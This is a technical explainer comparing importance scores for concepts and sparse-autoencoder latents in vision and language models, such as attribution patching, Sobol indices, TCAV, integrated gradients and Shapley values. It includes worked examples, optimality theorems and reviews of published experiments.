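Marks and colleagues went beyond ranking latents to look for circuits, which are small sets of components, in this case latents, that together produce a behaviour. One test case was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer.

They built prompt pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, then attached 19 SAEs to the model. One is on the embedding, and each of the six layers has three: one on the output of the attention block, one on the output of the feedforward block (the MLP), and one on the residual stream, the running total to which both blocks add their outputs. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, so together they have over 620,000 for every position in the prompt.

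Marks and colleagues report that the SAEs' reconstruction error makes up 1 to 15% of the variance. Instead of discarding it, they write the activation as

z = Σ u_i v_i + b + ε,

where b is the bias and ε is the error on this input, and treat ε as one more component of the model. The model's output is then exactly what it was before, so the scores apply to the original model and not, as in the framework of Fel and colleagues, to a reconstruction. The error also receives a score of its own, computed like that of a latent but with a vector in place of a single number, which indicates how much of the behaviour the dictionaries fail to capture. A large score for ε is a warning that a list of the top latents will be incomplete.

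A program normally computes the error ε as z minus the reconstruction. Increasing u_i then changes the reconstruction and ε by equal and opposite amounts, so z stays the same and every latent has a slope of zero. Marks and colleagues prevent this by treating ε as a constant when they compute the slopes for latents. The slope for latent i is then ∇_z m · v_i, the dot product of the gradient at the layer's activation and the decoder direction.

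They score every latent and every error at every position, average the scores over the prompt pairs, and keep the latents and errors whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They weight a connection from an earlier latent to a later one by multiplying the change in the earlier latent, the slope of the later latent with respect to the earlier one, and the slope of m with respect to the later latent. For connections that skip intermediate blocks, they subtract the effect that runs through those blocks to avoid counting it twice.

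With a threshold of 0.1, the circuit for the athlete sentences had 86 components. Some respond to whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others respond to the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where another group promotes the matching verb forms. This is a plausible account of how the model handles these sentences, and the circuit is small enough to check by hand.

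The result depends strongly on the threshold. Marks and colleagues set every component outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the metric remained, on a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the intact model). The 86-component circuit scored only 0.21. They had set the threshold high to keep the number of components manageable, and larger circuits recovered more.

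Hanna and Mueller applied the same method to sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill", which a reader may at first misread. With a threshold of 0.1 on the same model, they obtained a circuit of 155 latents with a value of 0.20 for one sentence type, and a circuit of 65 latents with a value of 3.48 for another. A value far above 1 means the circuit alone shows a much stronger preference than the whole model, presumably because the threshold removed many latents that each push slightly the other way. Small scores can therefore add up to a large joint effect, which a list of top latents leaves out.

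### From one prompt to a whole dataset

Each of these scores applies to one latent at one position in one prompt. General claims about the model require combining scores, and researchers do this in several ways.

Marks and colleagues combine a latent's scores across token positions differently depending on the data. The agreement sentences all follow a template in which the second token is always the subject, so they treat the same latent at two positions as two components and average each over the prompts. On ordinary text, where the fifth token has no fixed role, they sum a latent's scores over all positions before averaging over prompts. Summing favours latents that are active often. A latent that contributes 0.05 at each of 40 positions totals 2, which is more than one that contributes 1.5 only at the word that decides the answer. Summing also lets contributions of opposite sign at different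 positions cancel.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel when they are averaged over prompts. Syed and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute values. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) uses the root mean square over samples instead. It scores connections between the latents of two SAEs, with the activation of a later latent as the metric and integrated gradients as the estimate.

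The way effects are averaged over prompts can change the ranking of latents. Suppose latent A has an effect of 1 on each of four prompts, latent B has an effect of 4 on one prompt and 0 on the others, and latent C has effects of 2, −2, 2 and −2. The plain mean gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. The mean of absolute values gives C a score of 2 and A and B a score of 1. The root mean square gives B and C a score of 2 and A a score of 1. The mean is the natural summary for a latent that has a similar effect on every prompt, while the root mean square is better at finding latents that have large effects on a few prompts.

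Kramár and colleagues mix two of these summaries. They define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they average the absolute values of the estimates, so that estimates of opposite sign don't cancel and hide an important component. By their definition C contributes nothing, yet it gets a high estimate. This error is reasonable if someone then measures the actual effects of the top candidates, which would expose C. Without that step, C would stay near the top of the list.

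### The same quantities in vision and language

The formulas for latents are close relatives of the ones for vision concepts. With a zero baseline, a_patch − a is just −a, and attribution patching becomes

−a · ∂m/∂a,

which is minus gradient times activation. Hanna and Mueller write the score without the minus sign. Their version describes what the latent contributes to m, whereas the version in Marks and colleagues describes what removing the latent does to m. The rankings by absolute value are identical, but anyone who reads "positive" as "supports the behaviour" will get one of them backwards.

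Concept occlusion in vision is the zero-baseline indirect effect with the sign reversed, except that the two treat the reconstruction error differently. ICE's contributions for the last layer of an image classifier are gradient times activation, which is exact there because that part of the network is linear.

TCAV uses the same slope, ∇_z m · v, but keeps only its sign. It could therefore give the maximum score of 1 to an SAE latent that is zero on every zebra photograph, if increasing it slightly would raise the zebra score on all of them. With a zero baseline, that latent's indirect effect and its attribution-patching estimate are both zero. If the baseline comes from a contrasting prompt, a latent that is inactive on the original prompt can have a nonzero effect, provided it is active on the contrasting one.

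### What scale changed

CRAFT used 25 concepts in all its experiments. With 32 rows of masks, scoring k concepts takes 32(k + 2) runs, so 25 concepts need only 864 runs per image. An SAE with 16,384 latents would need over half a million runs for one layer and one input. The run counts below are calculated from the formulas for a single layer.

| Score | 25 concepts | 100 active latents | 16,384 latents |
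|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one at a time: k + 1 | 26 | 101 | 16,385 |
| Total Sobol index: 32(k + 2) | 864 | 3,264 | 524,352 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 12 forward, 10 backward | 12 forward, 10 backward | 12 forward, 10 backward |

The last column overstates the problem, because only active latents need masks. CRAFT's masks multiply the coefficients, so a latent at zero stays at zero whatever the mask, and its index is known to be zero without any computation. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the average number of active latents per position was between 54 and 215, except for the embedding and the first feedforward block, where it was 5 or fewer. For 100 active latents at one position, the Sobol estimate takes about 3,300 runs and ablation takes 101, both of which are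 feasible.

CRAFT's masks could also work with a contrasting prompt. Its appendix gives a general formula for masking a coefficient u, um + (1 − m)μ, in which the mask m moves u towards a baseline μ. It then sets μ to zero. If μ were instead the latent's activation on the other prompt, the masks would also vary latents that are active only on that prompt, and the number of latents to vary would at most double.

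Measurement takes a lot of compute because language-model researchers score many layers and positions at once. The averages that Marks and colleagues report add up to about 1,860 active latents per position across their 19 SAEs. A six-token prompt then has around 11,000, which means 11,000 runs for ablation and about 360,000 for Sobol indices. Larger models require far more runs. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) consider testing every latent of Gemma-2-2B at every position of a 100-token prompt. With 26 layers and about 16,000 latents in each, that is about 42 million combinations (the paper says 4.2 million). They first narrow the search to the latents with the highest indirect effects, and still end up with 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, latent and position for predicting a single token. Kramár and colleagues count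 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position.

Each run also takes more compute, because patching an early layer of a language model means rerunning almost all of it. Averaging over a dataset repeats this work for every prompt. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) says that the compute for activation patching scales with the number of prompts times the number of components, while attribution patching scales with the number of prompts alone.

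### Does cost alone explain the move to gradients?

The choice of score follows the size of the dictionary more closely than the type of model. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* extracts a small number of NMF concepts from RoBERTa, a language model, and ranks them with Sobol indices, as CRAFT does. In vision, *FACE* (2025) still uses Sobol indices rather than TCAV. Marks and colleagues say they use linear approximations to reduce computation, and they chose the slower integrated gradients because their model was small enough.

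Fel and colleagues had rejected gradients because they are noisy, especially far from the output, and a larger dictionary does not reduce the noise. Attribution patching can tolerate some noise because it uses the gradient to estimate an indirect effect, which can be measured directly for any given latent. TCAV has no such check, because the slope itself is the score. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the attribution patching estimate, then go down the list, patching each one to measure its actual effect. This rules out components that only looked important, but it can miss important ones with estimates near zero. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components together to put a statistical bound on what the ranking missed.

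*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of real patches to correct the other estimates. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, which suggests that a few well-chosen measurements can correct much of it.

These researchers seem to have chosen to approximate ablation rather than the Sobol index because it suited their purpose, not to save compute. Marks and colleagues would probably have measured indirect effects even with unlimited compute. Activation patching was already an established way of finding out which attention heads and neurons produce a behaviour, and researchers then applied it to latents. Someone tracing a circuit needs to know which latents push the model towards "is" and which towards "are". A Sobol index can't show this because it measures variance, which has no sign. They also plan to patch or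 remove particular latents later, so it makes sense to estimate the effect of doing that.

They do lose the Sobol index's ability to detect redundancy. Fillingham and colleagues point out that one circuit found by Marks and colleagues contains several "plural nouns" latents in different layers, with many connections between them. If any one of several such latents is enough to determine the verb, all of them get low scores, as the logo and the light did under occlusion. More accurate gradients wouldn't help in that case, because each latent's indirect effect is itself small.

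## What the mathematics says about agreement

Vision and language researchers use different importance scores, but if everything after the chosen layer is linear, several of these scores are provably equal, and simple formulas relate the others to that shared value.

### The layer before a linear output

ICE uses this layer because the class score there is a weighted sum of the concept coefficients. Without the reconstruction error, and with W and b again the weights and bias of the final linear map, the score is

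y = b + Σ_i u_i w_i, with w_i = v_i · W.

Here w_i is the slope for concept i, and c_i = u_i w_i is its contribution. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues work out what each score becomes in this layer:

- The gradient is w_i, whatever the coefficients are.
- Gradient times activation is u_i w_i = c_i.
- Occlusion deletes one term from the sum, so the class score falls by c_i.
- Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also give c_i, because the slope is w_i along the whole path.
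- RISE averages the output over random masks that leave concept i at full strength. The other masks average ½, which gives (b + ½ Σ_j c_j) + ½c_i. The part in brackets is the same for every concept, so RISE ranks concepts by c_i too.

Their appendix gives ½c_i for integrated gradients. The extra ½ comes from differentiating g(αuVᵀ) with respect to u, which introduces a factor of α, whereas the definition uses the slope of g at the point αu. The ranking is unaffected, but integrated gradients scores should add up to the full change in output between the baseline and the image, and scores of ½c_i would add up to only half of it.

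The framework also includes two scores computed from gradients taken after adding random noise to the coefficients. SmoothGrad is the average of these gradients, which equals w_i. VarGrad is their variance, which is zero for every concept because the noise doesn't change the gradient.

### Two optimality theorems

Fel and colleagues then prove two theorems about three tests of faithfulness:

- C-Deletion sets concepts to zero one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the output each time. A smaller area under the curve is better.
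- C-Insertion starts with all concepts at zero and adds them back, again starting with the highest score. A larger area is better.
- C-μFidelity removes random sets of m concepts and computes the correlation between the fall in output and the sum of the removed concepts' scores. The best possible value is 1.

They prove that, in the layer before a linear output, gradient times activation, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible C-Deletion and C-Insertion (Theorem 3.1) and a C-μFidelity of 1 (Theorem 3.2).

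The proof of Theorem 3.1 uses matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, but the idea is simple. Removing n concepts lowers the class score by the sum of their contributions, so the score falls most when the n concepts with the largest contributions are removed. The best set of three contains the best set of two, so removing concepts in order from largest contribution to smallest is best at every step. The same argument applies to insertion, where adding concepts raises the score.

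For Theorem 3.2, suppose each concept's score has the form αc_i + β with α > 0. Over a set of m concepts, the scores sum to α times the fall in output plus mβ. Because every set has the same size, mβ is constant and the correlation is exactly 1. If the sets had different sizes, RISE would generally lose its perfect correlation, because its mβ term would vary with set size.

Theorem 3.1 also has a general version, which covers any score φ for which c_i ≥ c_j implies φ_i ≥ φ_j. As written, this condition is too weak, because the proof requires a larger contribution to receive a strictly higher score. VarGrad, for example, gives every concept a score of zero, which meets the condition but provides no order in which to remove the concepts.

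"Optimal" here means optimal on tests that share the scores' definition of importance. All three tests set coefficients to zero and record the class score, which is what occlusion does for one concept at a time. The theorems show that four scores agree with one another and with these tests, but not that the definition is right. They also apply to the logit and not to the class probability, which depends on the other classes' scores too.

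### One image, several rankings

Even in this layer, some importance scores disagree. For example, if an image has coefficients u = (8, 1, 3) and the class score has slopes (0.5, 3, −2) and no bias, the contributions are 4, 3 and −6, so the class score is 1.

| Score | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.5 | 3 | −2 | Concept 2 |
| Gradient times activation, occlusion, integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | −6 | Concept 1 |
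| RISE | 2.5 | 2 | −2.5 | Concept 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | Concept 3 |
| TCAV | 1 | 1 | 0 | Concepts 1 and 2 tie |

Each of the three concepts ranks first on some score, and all the rankings are correct. Adding one unit of concept 2 would raise the class score most. Concept 1 provides most of the existing support for the class. Concept 3 has the largest influence, but it lowers the class score. TCAV shows only which slopes are positive.

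Fel and colleagues don't derive a formula for the Sobol index, but it follows from the definition. The masked output is Y = b + Σ_i c_i m_i. If only m_i varies, the variance of Y is c_i² Var(m). If all masks vary independently, it is Var(m) Σ_j c_j². Dividing one by the other gives

S_i = c_i² / Σ_j c_j²,

which is 16/61, 9/61 and 36/61 in the example. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the corresponding result for a general linear model: without correlation, each input's share of the variance is proportional to its squared coefficient times its own variance. Since Var(m) cancels, masks of 0 or 1 give the same indices here as masks spread evenly between them.

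Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so the Sobol index ranks concepts exactly as occlusion does when every concept contributes positively. When contributions have mixed signs, it ranks concepts by the absolute value of occlusion.

In a deletion test, removing the top concept in the Sobol ranking, concept 3, raises the class score from 1 to 7, while removing the top concept in the occlusion ranking, concept 1, lowers it to −3. The C-μFidelity of the Sobol indices on this image is −0.94, close to the worst possible value, whether m is 1 or 2. The indices correctly measure the size of each concept's influence and score badly only because the test also depends on its sign. One should check whether any concepts count against the class before concluding from such a test that the Sobol index is unfaithful.

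Agreement on every image doesn't guarantee agreement on a whole class, either. Suppose concepts A and B contribute 10 and 8 on one image, and 1 and 2 on another. Occlusion and the Sobol index then rank the concepts in the same order within each image. Averaged over the two images, occlusion ranks A first, with 5.5 against 5 for B. The Sobol indices are 0.61 and 0.39 on the first image, and 0.2 and 0.8 on the second, so their averages are 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. B comes first in this average because both images count equally.

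The simple formula also depends on drawing the masks independently. Coefficients are often correlated when they vary naturally across photographs, without masks. Iooss and Prieur analyse a model whose output equals its first input. The model does not use its second input, which has correlation ρ with the first. The second input's first-order index, the share of the output's variance it can explain alone, is ρ², and its total index is 0.

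If the model used only "tyre", but "tyre" and "asphalt" had a correlation of ρ = 0.8, asphalt would have a first-order index of ρ² = 0.64. Asphalt's total index would correctly be 0, but tyre's would fall to 1 − ρ² = 0.36, although tyre determines the whole output. Independent masks avoid both problems, but they produce activations unlike those the model normally has.

### Two concepts that interact

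For earlier layers, the rest of the network is not linear, so scores that agree in the last layer can differ. Two small functions, both evaluated at u = (1, 1), illustrate opposite kinds of interaction. For g = min(1, u₁ + u₂), either concept alone is enough for the full output of 1. For g = u₁u₂, removing either concept reduces the output from 1 to 0. Both functions are symmetric in u₁ and u₂, so within each function the two concepts get equal scores.

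| Score for each concept | min(1, u₁ + u₂) | u₁u₂ | What the number gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with or without the activation | 0 | 1 | Rate of change for a small step from the current values |
| Ablation | 0 | 1 | Loss from removing this concept alone |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | Part of the output that builds up through this concept as both grow together from zero |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | Gain from adding this concept, averaged over both orders |
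| Total Sobol index | 0.6 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | Share of the variance under masking that involves this concept |

The gradient of the minimum is 0 because u₁ + u₂ = 2 lies inside the flat part of the function. Ablating one concept also gives a score of 0 because the other still provides the full output. For the product, the gradient with respect to one concept equals the coefficient of the other, which is 1, and ablation also gives 1.

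Integrated gradients follow the path (α, α) from zero to the actual coefficients. On this path, the minimum has slope 1 until α = ½ and 0 afterwards, so its slope averages 0.5. The product has slope α, which also averages 0.5.

The Shapley value here divides the output, whereas ConceptSHAP divides completeness. For the minimum, the concept added first gains 1 and the other gains 0, and for the product these gains are reversed. In both cases, each concept's average over the two orders is 0.5.

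With masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the product Y = m₁m₂ has a mean of 1/4 and a mean square of 1/9, so its variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. With m₂ fixed, the variance from m₁ is m₂²/12, which averages 1/36. The Sobol index of m₁ is therefore (1/36)/(7/144) = 4/7.

For the minimum, Y has a mean of 5/6 and a mean square of 3/4, so its variance is 1/18. When m₂ is fixed at 1 − r, Y rises with m₁ until m₁ reaches r, then stays at 1. The variance from m₁ is therefore r³/3 − r⁴/4, which averages 1/12 − 1/20 = 1/30 over all values of r. The index is (1/30)/(1/18) = 0.6.

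Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give these two functions the same scores, although removing one concept has no effect on the first and reduces the second to zero. With two concepts, a concept's Shapley value is the average of the change in output when it is added to an input with neither concept and the drop in output when it is removed from an input with both. These changes are 1 and 0 for the minimum, and 0 and 1 for the product, so the average is 1/2 for both functions.

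The Sobol index hardly distinguishes the functions either. Ablation does, but as with the logo and the light, its scores don't add up to the joint effect, which is 1 for both functions. They sum to 0 for one and 2 for the other. A sum smaller than the effect of ablating the concepts together points to redundancy, and a larger sum points to concepts that work only in combination.

### How scores divide an interaction

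Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give a general account of these differences. They split the output into an independent effect of each variable, which is what the variable alone adds to the baseline, and an interaction effect of each group of variables. For a pair, the interaction effect is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting both independent effects. They wrote the analysis for inputs such as pixels, but it also applies to concept coefficients.

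In the minimum, each concept has an independent effect of 1 and their interaction is −1. In the product, the independent effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. Deng and colleagues prove that occlusion assigns the whole interaction to every member of a group, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. Each concept in the minimum therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0 under occlusion and 1 − ½ = 0.5 under the Shapley value.

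Their example with more variables is a study-room classifier with the output 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. If all three are present, the output is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, a total of 9. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each, a total of 5.

Integrated gradients divide an interaction according to the exponents in the function's Taylor expansion around the baseline. For the term u₁²u₂, concept 1 gets two thirds and concept 2 gets one third, whereas the Shapley value gives each a half. Gradient times activation multiplies the term by the exponent, because u₁ · ∂(u₁²u₂)/∂u₁ = 2u₁²u₂. At u = (1, 1), the scores for the two concepts are then:

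- gradient times activation: 2 and 1
- occlusion: 1 and 1
- integrated gradients: ⅔ and ⅓
- Shapley value: ½ and ½
- total Sobol index: 0.76 and 0.43.

Gradient times activation is therefore reliable for terms with exponent 1, even though it doesn't divide interactions. It is wrong for curved terms, including those with only one concept. For u₁³, removing concept 1 costs u₁³, but gradient times activation gives three times as much. (Deng and colleagues describe this score as using only an independent effect, but they mean the effect in a linear model built from the gradient at the input, not in the original function.)

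The rule for exponents requires a function with a Taylor expansion, which min(1, u₁ + u₂) lacks at its kink. Networks with ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, have many such kinks. Deng and colleagues suggest studying a smooth approximation of ReLU, but one can still compute integrated gradients directly. For min(1, 3u₁ + u₂), the output reaches 1 a quarter of the way along the path, so the integrated gradients scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The Shapley values remain 0.5 each because either concept alone is still enough to bring the output to 1. The two methods gave the same answer for min(1, u₁ + u₂) only because the concepts were interchangeable.

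Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful score should give each independent effect entirely to its own variable, give interactions only to the variables involved, and distribute each interaction exactly once. The Shapley value and integrated gradients meet all three conditions, while occlusion fails the third. These are good rules for dividing the output into shares. But someone who plans to remove a single concept needs to know the resulting loss, which occlusion gives exactly, even though the losses for individual concepts don't sum to the total.

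The argument behind Theorem 3.1 also fails when concepts interact. On the van where either the logo or the blue light is enough for 6 points, suppose the wheels add another 2. The single removal that lowers the score most is the wheels, but the pair that lowers it most is the logo and the light, so no order of removal can be best at both steps.

Ablation scores the wheels 2 and the other concepts 0, so it removes the wheels first. The class score falls from 8 to 6, stays at 6 after the second removal, and drops to 0 after the third. The Shapley values are 3 for the logo, 3 for the light and 2 for the wheels. Removing the concepts in that order leaves the class score at 8 after the first removal, then lowers it to 2 and 0. The area under this curve is 14, compared with 16 for ablation. A score can therefore perfectly predict the effect of removing any single concept and still do worse on C-Deletion.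 Fel and colleagues stress that their result holds only in the penultimate layer.

### Necessity and sufficiency

With the minimum, each concept is sufficient for the output but not necessary, while the product requires both concepts and neither is sufficient alone. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* also uses "necessary" and "sufficient" to distinguish TCAV from completeness, but defines them by how often concepts and predictions occur together.

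The paper starts from three axioms. A measure of importance should add up over examples. Splitting an example into two with the same concept value and prediction, and dividing its probability between them, should not change the measure. The measure should be high when concept and prediction match. Necessity is then the average amount of the concept in images the model assigns to the class, E[c(x) | f(x) = 1]. Sufficiency is the average prediction among images that contain the concept, E[f(x) | c(x) = 1].

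Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 photographs as police vans. Asphalt appears in 95 of these and in 400 of the others, while the word "Police" appears in 40 of them and nowhere else. Asphalt then has a necessity of 95% (95 of 100) and a sufficiency of 19% (95 of 495), while the word "Police" has a necessity of 40% (40 of 100) and a sufficiency of 100% (40 of 40). The two measures rank the concepts in opposite orders, and neither involves changing anything in the model.

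The theorem applies to a continuous version of TCAV that averages the derivatives instead of counting the positive ones. It assumes that the concept comes from the last layer, that activations a and weights W have unit length, and that the model assigns an image to the class when a · W exceeds a threshold θ. It defines the amount of the concept as the projection a · v, where v is the concept vector. If θ is at least 1 − ε²/8 and there are enough images, continuous TCAV differs from necessity by less than ε, with high probability.

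The proof works because a threshold θ near 1 forces every activation in the class to point almost along W. The amount of the concept in an image, a · v, is then almost equal to the derivative, W · v. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only if θ is at least 0.99875, which means that all activations in the class must lie within about 3 degrees of W. If they lie up to 30 degrees from W, the theorem allows an error of just over 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

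This is a strong assumption, and when it fails, a derivative and a frequency can be very different. The police van example in ACE suggests this: asphalt appeared in almost every photograph but was unimportant by its TCAV score. ACE used the usual count of positive derivatives in an earlier layer, so the example is not a strict counterexample, but it is a reason not to read a high TCAV score as proof that the class needs the concept.

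The theorem already given for a single yes/no concept and a two-class model links completeness to sufficiency. Its formula contains absolute values, so a concept that appears only when the model rejects the class can also score highly. "Sufficient" here means that the concept reveals the prediction, whether the model accepts or rejects the class.

This theorem does not cover ConceptSHAP because ConceptSHAP scores concepts in sets. In the XOR example of Yeh and colleagues, each concept scores 1/k because it completes a sufficient set in which every concept is also necessary.

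## Removing and adding concepts in vision models

For layers before the last one, the mathematics explains why importance scores differ, but not by how much on real networks. Vision researchers have mostly tried to find out by removing concepts. If a ranking is right, deleting its top concepts should quickly ruin the prediction, and adding them to an empty activation should quickly restore it.

### How the tests work

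C-Deletion and C-Insertion, the tests in the first optimality theorem, both begin with the highest-scoring concept. The result is the area under the curve of class score against number of concepts removed or added. (The main text of the 2023 framework describes insertion in increasing order of importance, but in the appendix Fel and colleagues add the highest first, and only that order makes a larger area better.)

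Suppose the lettering on a police van contributes 5 points to the class score, the tyres 3, the blue light 2 and the asphalt 0, and these contributions add up. Deleting the concepts in that order takes the score from 10 to 5, 2, 0 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 12, or 0.30 of the maximum of 40. The reverse order gives scores of 10, 10, 8, 5 and 0 and a fraction of 0.70, and random orders average 0.50. A good deletion curve falls steeply and then flattens, while a good insertion curve rises steeply and then flattens. If some concepts lower the class score, a good curve overshoots its final value. For example, with contributions of 4, 3 and −6, the best insertion order takes the score from 0 to 4, then to 7, and finally down to 1.

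When contributions add up, the insertion curve is the deletion curve turned upside down, so the two tests always agree. Interactions can make them disagree completely. In the van example, either the logo or the light is enough for 6 points, and the wheels add 2. The best insertion order is logo, wheels, light, because it reaches the full 8 points after two concepts. The same order is the worst for deletion, because the score is still 8 after the first removal and 6 after the second. A good deletion order removes both members of a redundant pair early, whereas a good insertion order adds only one of them early.

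C-μFidelity also depends on the sizes of the scores, because it correlates the summed scores of random sets of m concepts with the fall in output when those sets are removed. For the van with four concepts, the Sobol indices are 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 and 0. These rank the concepts correctly, so deletion and insertion give the best possible results. The C-μFidelity is 0.95 instead of 1, because squaring the contributions exaggerates the importance of the lettering.

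### Three experiments on ImageNet

In the earliest of these experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE by editing pixels instead of coefficients. They took 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes to which they had applied ACE, cut each image into segments at several resolutions, and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then removed or added concepts in order of TCAV score and recorded Inception-V3's accuracy. They wanted to find the "smallest sufficient concepts", the smallest set that is enough for a correct prediction, and the "smallest destroying concepts", the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

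Adding just the top five concepts brought the network "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means to about 80% of it. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted random and reversed orders, but no ranking from another importance score. The experiment is therefore evidence that TCAV ranks concepts better than chance, but not that it ranks them better than other scores do. A random order also controls only for the number of concepts removed. If the top concepts tend to be whole objects and the others small patches of texture, removing the top five deletes more of the image than removing five at random, which would lower accuracy even if only the deleted area mattered.

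In a second test, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 images per class. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1% of the time (the paper gives 0.001%). They list basketball jerseys among the patterns that seem to be enough for the network to recognize a class. This makes the high rank of jerseys more believable, though it doesn't show that they matter more than the ball.

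For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores as measures of concept importance. They drew 100,000 random ImageNet images from unspecified classes for each of five seeds. On a ResNet50V2, they deleted and inserted the same concepts in the order given by each score and recorded the logit of the predicted class. The Sobol order gave steeper curves in both tests. The result also held when they replaced NMF with PCA or either of two other factorisation methods.

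The comparison was published as curves, with shading for the standard deviation over the five seeds, but without the areas under them. The curves show that Sobol indices performed best, but readers have to judge the margin by eye. The number of images makes random error small, but the margin could still differ on another network.

The experiment also doesn't show why TCAV performed worse. Fel and colleagues had attributed this to noisy gradients, but TCAV also discards the size of the gradient and ignores how much of the concept an image contains. Ranking by gradient times activation would have distinguished these explanations, because it uses the same gradient but takes both its size and the amount of the concept into account. When the output is a linear function of the concepts, that ranking is provably the best possible on these tests.

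In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues broadened the comparison to eight scores on a ResNet-50, using NMF concepts for 10 ImageNet classes. They drew these from a family that includes the scores already described and HSIC, which switches concepts on and off at random and measures the statistical dependence between a concept's presence and the output. They computed integrated gradients with 30 steps. They report extracting concepts from 16,000 images per class, presumably crops, since ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training images per class.

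They repeated all three tests at four depths, from the second block to the fifth. On average, the scores were more faithful in blocks closer to the output on every test. They again show the size of the differences between scores only in plots, and they don't state which score did best in the earlier blocks.

The trend roughly matches the optimality theorems, since the four scores they cover all reach the best possible value after the last block. Only results from earlier blocks can distinguish these four scores, and the missing numbers would matter most to someone who wants to score concepts in an early layer.

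### What the area depends on besides the ranking

Differences between the dictionaries could explain some of that trend. If each of the van's four concepts had contributed 2.5 points, every order of removal would have given a deletion area of 0.50. With contributions of 5, 3, 2 and 0, the best order gives 0.30. A smaller area can therefore come from a better ranking or from a dictionary that concentrates the class score in fewer concepts. This doesn't affect CRAFT's comparison, where two scores rank the same concepts, but it can affect comparisons between blocks of a network, because each block has its own dictionary.

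The same ambiguity affects *FACE*, the 2025 method that still uses Sobol indices. FACE extracts concepts with NMF but adds a penalty when the model's predictions on the reconstruction differ from those on the original activations, because reconstructions can change the prediction. On one set of COCO images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, the network kept the right label for only 40% of images in the "train" class when it received CRAFT's reconstructions. A deletion curve of accuracy on this class would therefore start at 40%, before any concept was removed.

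FACE's evaluation covers 10,000 images from 10 ImageNet classes, 5,000 from 5 COCO classes and 4,000 from 4 classes of CelebA, a dataset of faces. It uses 25 concepts per class. C-Del here is the area over the accuracy curve, so higher is better. C-Gini measures how concentrated the importance scores are, with values near 1 when a few concepts have almost all the importance. These are the results for the ResNet-34:

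| Extraction method | ImageNet C-Del | ImageNet C-Gini | COCO C-Del | COCO C-Gini | CelebA C-Del | CelebA C-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.632 | 0.623 | 0.365 | 0.662 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.691 | 0.874 | 0.604 | 0.901 |
| FACE | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.947 | 0.635 | 0.928 |

FACE's lead over CRAFT on C-Del ranges from 0.20 on COCO to 0.03 on CelebA, where it is smaller than the standard deviation of CRAFT's five runs (0.036). The method with the more concentrated scores has the higher C-Del on all three datasets and on a second network, MobileNetV2, so some of FACE's lead may come from concentration. With Sobol scoring held fixed, deletion and insertion both improved sharply as the number of concepts rose from 5 to 25, then levelled off.

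These results add no evidence for Sobol indices, because the experiments vary the dictionary and keep the score fixed. FACE adopted CRAFT's combination of NMF and Sobol indices because it had produced interpretable concepts. The experiments could also have tested the score, since FACE works in the penultimate layer, where sorting concepts by coefficient times weight gives the best possible deletion curve for the logit. Comparing the Sobol curve with this curve and with one from a random order would show how much of the possible improvement over random the Sobol ranking achieves on each dictionary.

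### Gradient scores for SAE latents in vision transformers

Gradient times activation has also reached SAEs in vision, though as a way to improve heatmaps. The method in *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (Sula, 2026) computes a score for each patch t of an image:

s_t = Σ_i u_{t,i} (∇_t · v_i) = ∇_t · â_t,

where ∇_t is the gradient at that patch, u_{t,i} is the activation of latent i there, and â_t is the SAE's reconstruction without its bias. These scores then strengthen or weaken patches in an existing heatmap.

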